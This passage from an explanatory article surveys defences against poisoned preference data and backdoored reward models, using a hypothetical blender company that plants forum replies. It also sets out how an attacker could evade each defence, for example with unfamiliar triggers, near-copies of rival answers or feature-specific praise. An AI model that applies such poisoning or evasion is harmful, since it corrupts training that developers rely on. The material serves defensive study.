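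That conclusion rests on the similarity measurements, not on a test of an actual detector, and another of their measurements is less favourable to the attacker. On the Reddit data, token frequencies differed about three times as much between planted and popular replies as between popular and rejected ones (a divergence of 0.319 compared with 0.108). Each planted reply may look normal, while a few thousand together use noticeably different words. A developer could therefore count how often each brand appears in winning answers and investigate sudden increases, although a successful new product would also cause one.

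Ordinary test accuracy doesn't help either, because it hardly changes when so few test pairs involve the brand.

### Looking inside the reward model

Before a reward model produces a score, it turns the text into thousands of internal numbers called activations. Each activation usually mixes several concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. Many of these features match a recognisable concept, such as refusing a harmful request. If a planted preference has its own feature, a developer could search the data for pairs that activate it.

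Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used this method to find the pairs that matter most for safety. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons, and an autoencoder with 16,384 features. They looked for features that differed most between chosen and rejected responses, had GPT-4o rate how relevant these were to safety, and kept 32. Each pair then received a score:

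safety score = (safe − unsafe feature activity per token in the chosen response) − (the same for the rejected response)

Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs raised the smaller model's safety result on RewardBench from 92.3 to 94.2 and the larger model's from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing a random 4% gave 93.0 and 94.3. The gains are modest, and they come from cleaning data that nobody had poisoned.

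The same scores also make an attack more efficient. When the researchers reversed the labels of the highest-scoring 5% of pairs, the smaller model's safety result fell to 71.8, while its result for ordinary chat rose from 89.4 to 91.3. Reversing a random 5% left the safety result at 92.8.

The cleaning method might undo this attack, because swapping the two responses in the formula changes the sign of the score. A pair from the top of the ranking would move to the bottom, where the cleaning would remove it. Shi and colleagues did not test this combination, and features taken from a poisoned reward model might be less reliable. The method would also have to change to catch the blender company, because praise for a blender has little to do with safety. Somebody would have to look for features that represent brands and decide which were suspicious.

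*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examined a 7-billion-parameter reward model that Rando and Tramèr had released publicly. Its training data was 10% poisoned, with "SUDO" as the trigger. Adding that word to the prompt reversed 92.5% of the model's correct preferences on a harmlessness test. The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish pairs with the trigger from normal ones. The classifier was right 92.7% of the time with autoencoder features, but only 54.3% of the time with the original activations, little better than guessing. On a truthfulness test, the figures were 99.3% and 88.7%.

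The researchers also repaired the scores without retraining the reward model. Suppressing the 200 features that the trigger raised most restored the correct order in 95.1% of triggered harmlessness pairs and left it intact in 95.6% of normal ones. Learning a correction to add to each score restored it in only 21.3% of the triggered pairs.

These results show that a backdoor can leave a clear trace inside a reward model. However, the classifier was trained and tested on the same trigger word, "SUDO", and a developer who already knew the trigger could search for it. The researchers tested unfamiliar variants of two other manipulations, using an unpoisoned reward model. Accuracy fell from 93.9% to 83.1% with new misleading phrases, and from 94.6% to 72.5% when a different language model wrote the paraphrases. An attacker who knew about the classifier would presumably choose an unfamiliar trigger.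 The method also inspects text as the reward model scores it, so it doesn't directly identify which training pairs to remove.

### The pairs that a detector misses

Even a good detector has trouble when poisoned pairs are rare. Suppose 1% of a dataset of 349,000 pairs is poisoned, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the clean pairs.

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
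| In the dataset | 3,490 | 345,510 | 349,000 |
| Flagged | 3,141 | 17,276 | 20,417 |
| Left in place | 349 | 328,234 | 328,583 |

Only about 15% of the flagged pairs are poisoned. Checking them all by hand would take about 340 hours at a minute each, and a reviewer might not recognise that a helpful answer mentioning a blender was planted. The developer could instead discard every flagged pair. This would lose 5% of the clean data, which is often acceptable, so the 349 poisoned pairs that were not flagged may matter more than the false alarms.

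Whether 349 pairs are enough depends on how many honest comparisons involve the brand. In the earlier simplified model, k planted wins and n honest comparisons gave a bonus of log(1 + 2k / n). With 100 honest comparisons, all 3,490 planted pairs produce a bonus of about 4.3 points. After detection, 349 planted pairs and about 95 honest ones remain, and the bonus is 2.1. Removing 90% of the poison therefore only halves the bonus. To reduce it below 0.1, the detector would have to catch all but five of the planted pairs.

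For a famous brand with 10,000 honest comparisons, by contrast, detection cuts the bonus from 0.53 to 0.07, so detection works best where the attack was already weak.

No experiment has tested such a small remainder on Reddit data. When *Best-of-Venom* reduced its planted pairs from 3,500 to 2,000 with a roughly similar mix, the rate at which the reward model preferred the planted reply to the original winner fell from 90% to 79%. The rate was 98% when all 2,000 pairs showed a planted reply beating a poor one, but the model largely ignored whether the mention was favourable. The planted pairs covered every subject in the dataset, so 349 pairs about soup alone might still considerably affect answers about soup.

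The detectors that Tong and colleagues tried on their poisoned judge were much worse than the one in this example. One looks for words whose removal makes a text more predictable. It caught 94% of responses containing the trigger "cf", but also flagged 83% of clean ones. At those rates, it would flag about 288,000 of the 349,000 pairs. Only about 1% of the flagged pairs would be poisoned, which is hardly better than choosing at random. A second detector, which looks for words that abruptly change the model's activations, caught none of the "cf" responses and flagged 20% of clean ones. The third used a language model to check whether the judge's written reasons matched its grade. It caught 26% of the "cf" responses and flagged 78% of clean ones.

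### Allowing for false labels

A developer who expects some labels to be wrong can build that expectation into the loss. Yang and colleagues compared their own methods with one such loss, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed for DPO in 2024:

corrected penalty = [(1 − ε) × (penalty with the given label) − ε × (penalty with the opposite label)] / (1 − 2ε)

Here ε is the assumed share of flipped labels, which must be below one half. If every label has the same chance ε of being flipped, the penalties for the wrong label cancel on average. The penalty for the correct label has an average weight of ((1 − ε)² − ε²) / (1 − 2ε), which equals 1, so the loss is on average the same as with clean labels.

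Against planted comparisons, this correction can make matters worse. Random errors pull every win rate toward 50%, and the correction reverses this by fitting a more extreme rate:

corrected win rate = (observed win rate − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

In the earlier example with 300 planted wins, the brand won 87.5% of its comparisons and earned a bonus of 1.95. With ε set to 10%, the corrected win rate is 96.9% and the bonus rises to 3.4. The correction treats the brand's losses as probable mistakes, although they all come from honest voters.

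Yang and colleagues designed their October 2026 method to counter deliberately flipped preference labels. It removes the K pairs whose responses differ most in their features, because flipping those labels could have the greatest effect, and trains with DPO on the rest. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

The method's guarantee on how far the trained policy can end up from a clean one holds whichever labels the attacker flips, up to K of them, so it also covers an attacker who knows about the defence. It depends on several assumptions:

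- The policy has the simplified form described earlier, with fixed features.
- Training stays within a limited distance of the starting model.
- The developer knows an upper limit on the number of flips. If the limit is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, training loses good data.
- The attacker only flips labels and doesn't add or rewrite any text.

The last assumption excludes the blender company, which writes its own answers. It could copy most of a rival answer and add its brand name, so that the two responses had similar features and the pair was not removed. Each such pair would have less effect, but the effects of many pairs could add up.

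The main experiments used 160,000 pairs from SHP and flipped 30% of the labels. One attack flipped exactly the pairs with the greatest potential effect. After those pairs were removed, the policy's divergence from the clean policy fell from 0.155 to 0.018. This is the easiest case for the method, because the method removes every flipped pair.

The second attack chose which preferences to flip so as to push the policy toward a particular target. Removal alone left the policy's weights slightly further from the clean ones than ordinary DPO did (32.3 compared with 30.7). Removal worked better with an added penalty for moving away from the starting model, giving a divergence of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone. The researchers took this attack from their earlier work on ordinary DPO and did not adapt it to the defence.

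They also found that with smaller attacks, the lost data and the penalty could change the policy more than the attack did. This matters for forum data because a company promoting one product would rarely control close to 30% of the labels.

### Weighting data by its value to a trusted set

A developer with a small collection of trusted comparisons can use it to decide how much the rest should count. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, start with equal weights on all the noisy comparisons and train a reward model. They then calculate how the model's error on the trusted set would have changed if each training example had counted slightly more:

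new weight = old weight − step size × (change in trusted-set error per unit of extra weight)

Examples that reduce the error gain weight, and harmful ones lose weight until it reaches zero. Repeating this for a large model would take a lot of compute, so the researchers learn the weights with a smaller model. They can also train a simple rule to predict an example's weight from its text, so they can weight new data as it arrives.

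In one experiment, a reward model with half a billion parameters was trained on 155,577 votes from Chatbot Arena. The trusted set contained 6,796 comparisons in mathematics, science and coding. On separate test comparisons from the same subjects, the weighted model's loss was 0.578, about 15% lower than with equal weights. The best competing method, which only selected examples to keep, reached 0.619.

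The researchers also used 10,000 examples that the site had flagged as adversarial or as coming from bots, and they report that learned weights reduce the influence of adversarial examples. These examples are closer to a real attack than random errors are, but whoever produced them was presumably trying to manipulate the site, not this weighting method. The data therefore don't show how well the method would work against an attacker who had planned for it.

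An attacker could exploit gaps in the trusted set. Clear, well-organised answers about soup that also praise a particular blender might help a reward model score explanations in other subjects. If the trusted set contains nothing about kitchen equipment, those answers could gain weight, along with their praise for the blender. The developer could add trusted comparisons in which naming a brand makes no difference, but would need to cover many products or already suspect this one. The trusted set can at least be small enough for people to check every item.

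### When most comparisons are planted

If the attacker supplies most of the comparisons on a subject, none of these training methods can solve the problem from the comparisons alone. Suppose the brand wins 350 of the 400 comparisons it appears in. Readers may really prefer answers that recommend the blender, or the company may have planted 300 wins among 100 evenly split honest comparisons. The data could be identical in both cases, so no loss function can distinguish them. A majority vote would also favor the company's brand.

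The developer therefore needs information from elsewhere, such as a record of which accounts posted the answers or new judgments from people the company can't influence. Adding more forum data helps only if it contains honest comparisons involving the brand.

### Using separate sources

Planted data has a stronger effect when it is used for both fine-tuning and the reward model, so *Best-of-Venom* suggests getting the data for each from a different source. The researchers simulated this by having an unpoisoned reward model choose among responses from their poisoned policies. After fine-tuning and the first round of Best-of-N, this model picked few responses that mentioned the target, even though such responses were available and the poisoned reward model preferred them. In later rounds, when most responses mentioned the target, the unpoisoned model chose them too.

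The simulation probably understates the benefit. The researchers did not retrain any policy on the unpoisoned model's choices, so the later policies had already learned from the poisoned one. With an unpoisoned reward from the start, the policy might never have reached the point where most responses mentioned the target. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, training with a clean reward suppressed a backdoor from the fine-tuning data. The attacker did not respond to the separation in either case. The blender company could do so by posting on both forums, which takes more work but no new skills.

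A developer could also train separate reward models on different sites. Suppose models trained on Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora give the brand bonuses of 1.95, 0 and 0. Averaging the models' scores reduces the bonus to 0.65. Taking the median across the models of the difference between two answers' scores would remove it almost completely if the models otherwise agree. The company would then have to influence at least two of the three sites.

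This protection would mean relying partly on weaker reward models, since *WorldPM* found that Reddit and Quora produced less accurate ones than Stack Exchange. The models would also share any bias in the pretrained model they started from, and the company could post the same claims on every site. Apparently, nobody has tested a combination of reward models built from separate websites against an attacker.

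### Merging models

Merging averages the weights of two models that started from the same base model. Tong and colleagues merged two poisoned judges, one that gives grades and one that chooses between two responses. Merging reduced the attack's success to nearly 0%, the paper's headline result, but only for grading. The table shows how often the attacker's response received the top grade or won the comparison when the trigger was a rare word.

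| What the attacker controls | Top grade, before → after merging | Win, before → after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Text (web poisoning) | 1.3% → 1.3% | 31.2% → 46.2% |
| Text and labels | 25.0% → 0% | 25.0% → 12.5% |
| Text, labels and choice of items | 93.8% → 0% | 95.0% → 58.8% |

Reward models learn from comparisons, so the last column is probably more relevant. In that column, the strongest attack still won more than half the time. Merging didn't help with either task in the web case, which is the closest to the blender company's position. The average grade stayed at about 2.4 out of 5 and the win rate rose, though some of that rise may be chance because there were only 80 prompts.

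Further fine-tuning on clean data did nearly as well as merging in the grading test, reducing the strongest attack's success from 93.8% to 6.3%. But it requires data the developer knows to be clean, and it didn't lower the average grade in the web case either.

Tong and colleagues explain that merging dilutes the backdoor. Dilution should work best when the two models learned different things from their poisoned data. If two reward models both learned a two-point bonus from the same forum, their average would probably keep most of it. The researchers used the same attacks with and without merging, and did not try to build a backdoor that would survive merging.

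### Auditing for a particular brand

A developer can also test a finished reward model directly for an unwanted preference. For example, they can take an answer about soup, make copies that differ only in the brand name, and compare the scores. Any difference must come from the brand name, so a few copies can reveal a bonus that an accuracy test on thousands of ordinary pairs would miss.

An experiment in *Best-of-Venom* gives some idea of how well this might work. The researchers replaced each target in the planted replies with a similar name and measured how often the poisoned reward model still preferred the reply to the original winner. These are some of the results for favourable mentions in the Reddit data:

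| Original name → replacement | Preferred with the original name | Preferred with the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Shell → BP | 88.0% | 58.7% |
| Pfizer → Merck | 94.6% | 82.1% |
| Coca-Cola → Pepsi | 94.0% | 84.0% |
| Planned Parenthood → family planning clinics | 87.7% | 85.7% |

An audit based on these win rates would easily detect the preference for Shell but might miss the one for Planned Parenthood. The reward models had apparently learned to favour something besides the name, such as the subject or the way PaLM 2 wrote about it, so the version with the replacement name benefited too. Comparing the two versions' scores directly would probably detect smaller differences than counting wins against a third reply. The auditor should also include a version that names no brand, in case the model rewards every brand equally.

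The audit only works if it tests the right product name. A developer could automate the search by scoring thousands of names and investigating those with unusually high scores, much as Christian and colleagues scored every token in a reward model's vocabulary. But this would not find a backdoor that depends on an unknown trigger phrase.

*Best-of-Venom* used the name swap to understand what its reward models had learned, not as a defence, and no attacker tried to evade it. The blender company could evade the swap by praising a feature only its product has. If the reward favours "a 1,200-watt blender with a copper blade", swapping brand names won't reveal the poisoning.
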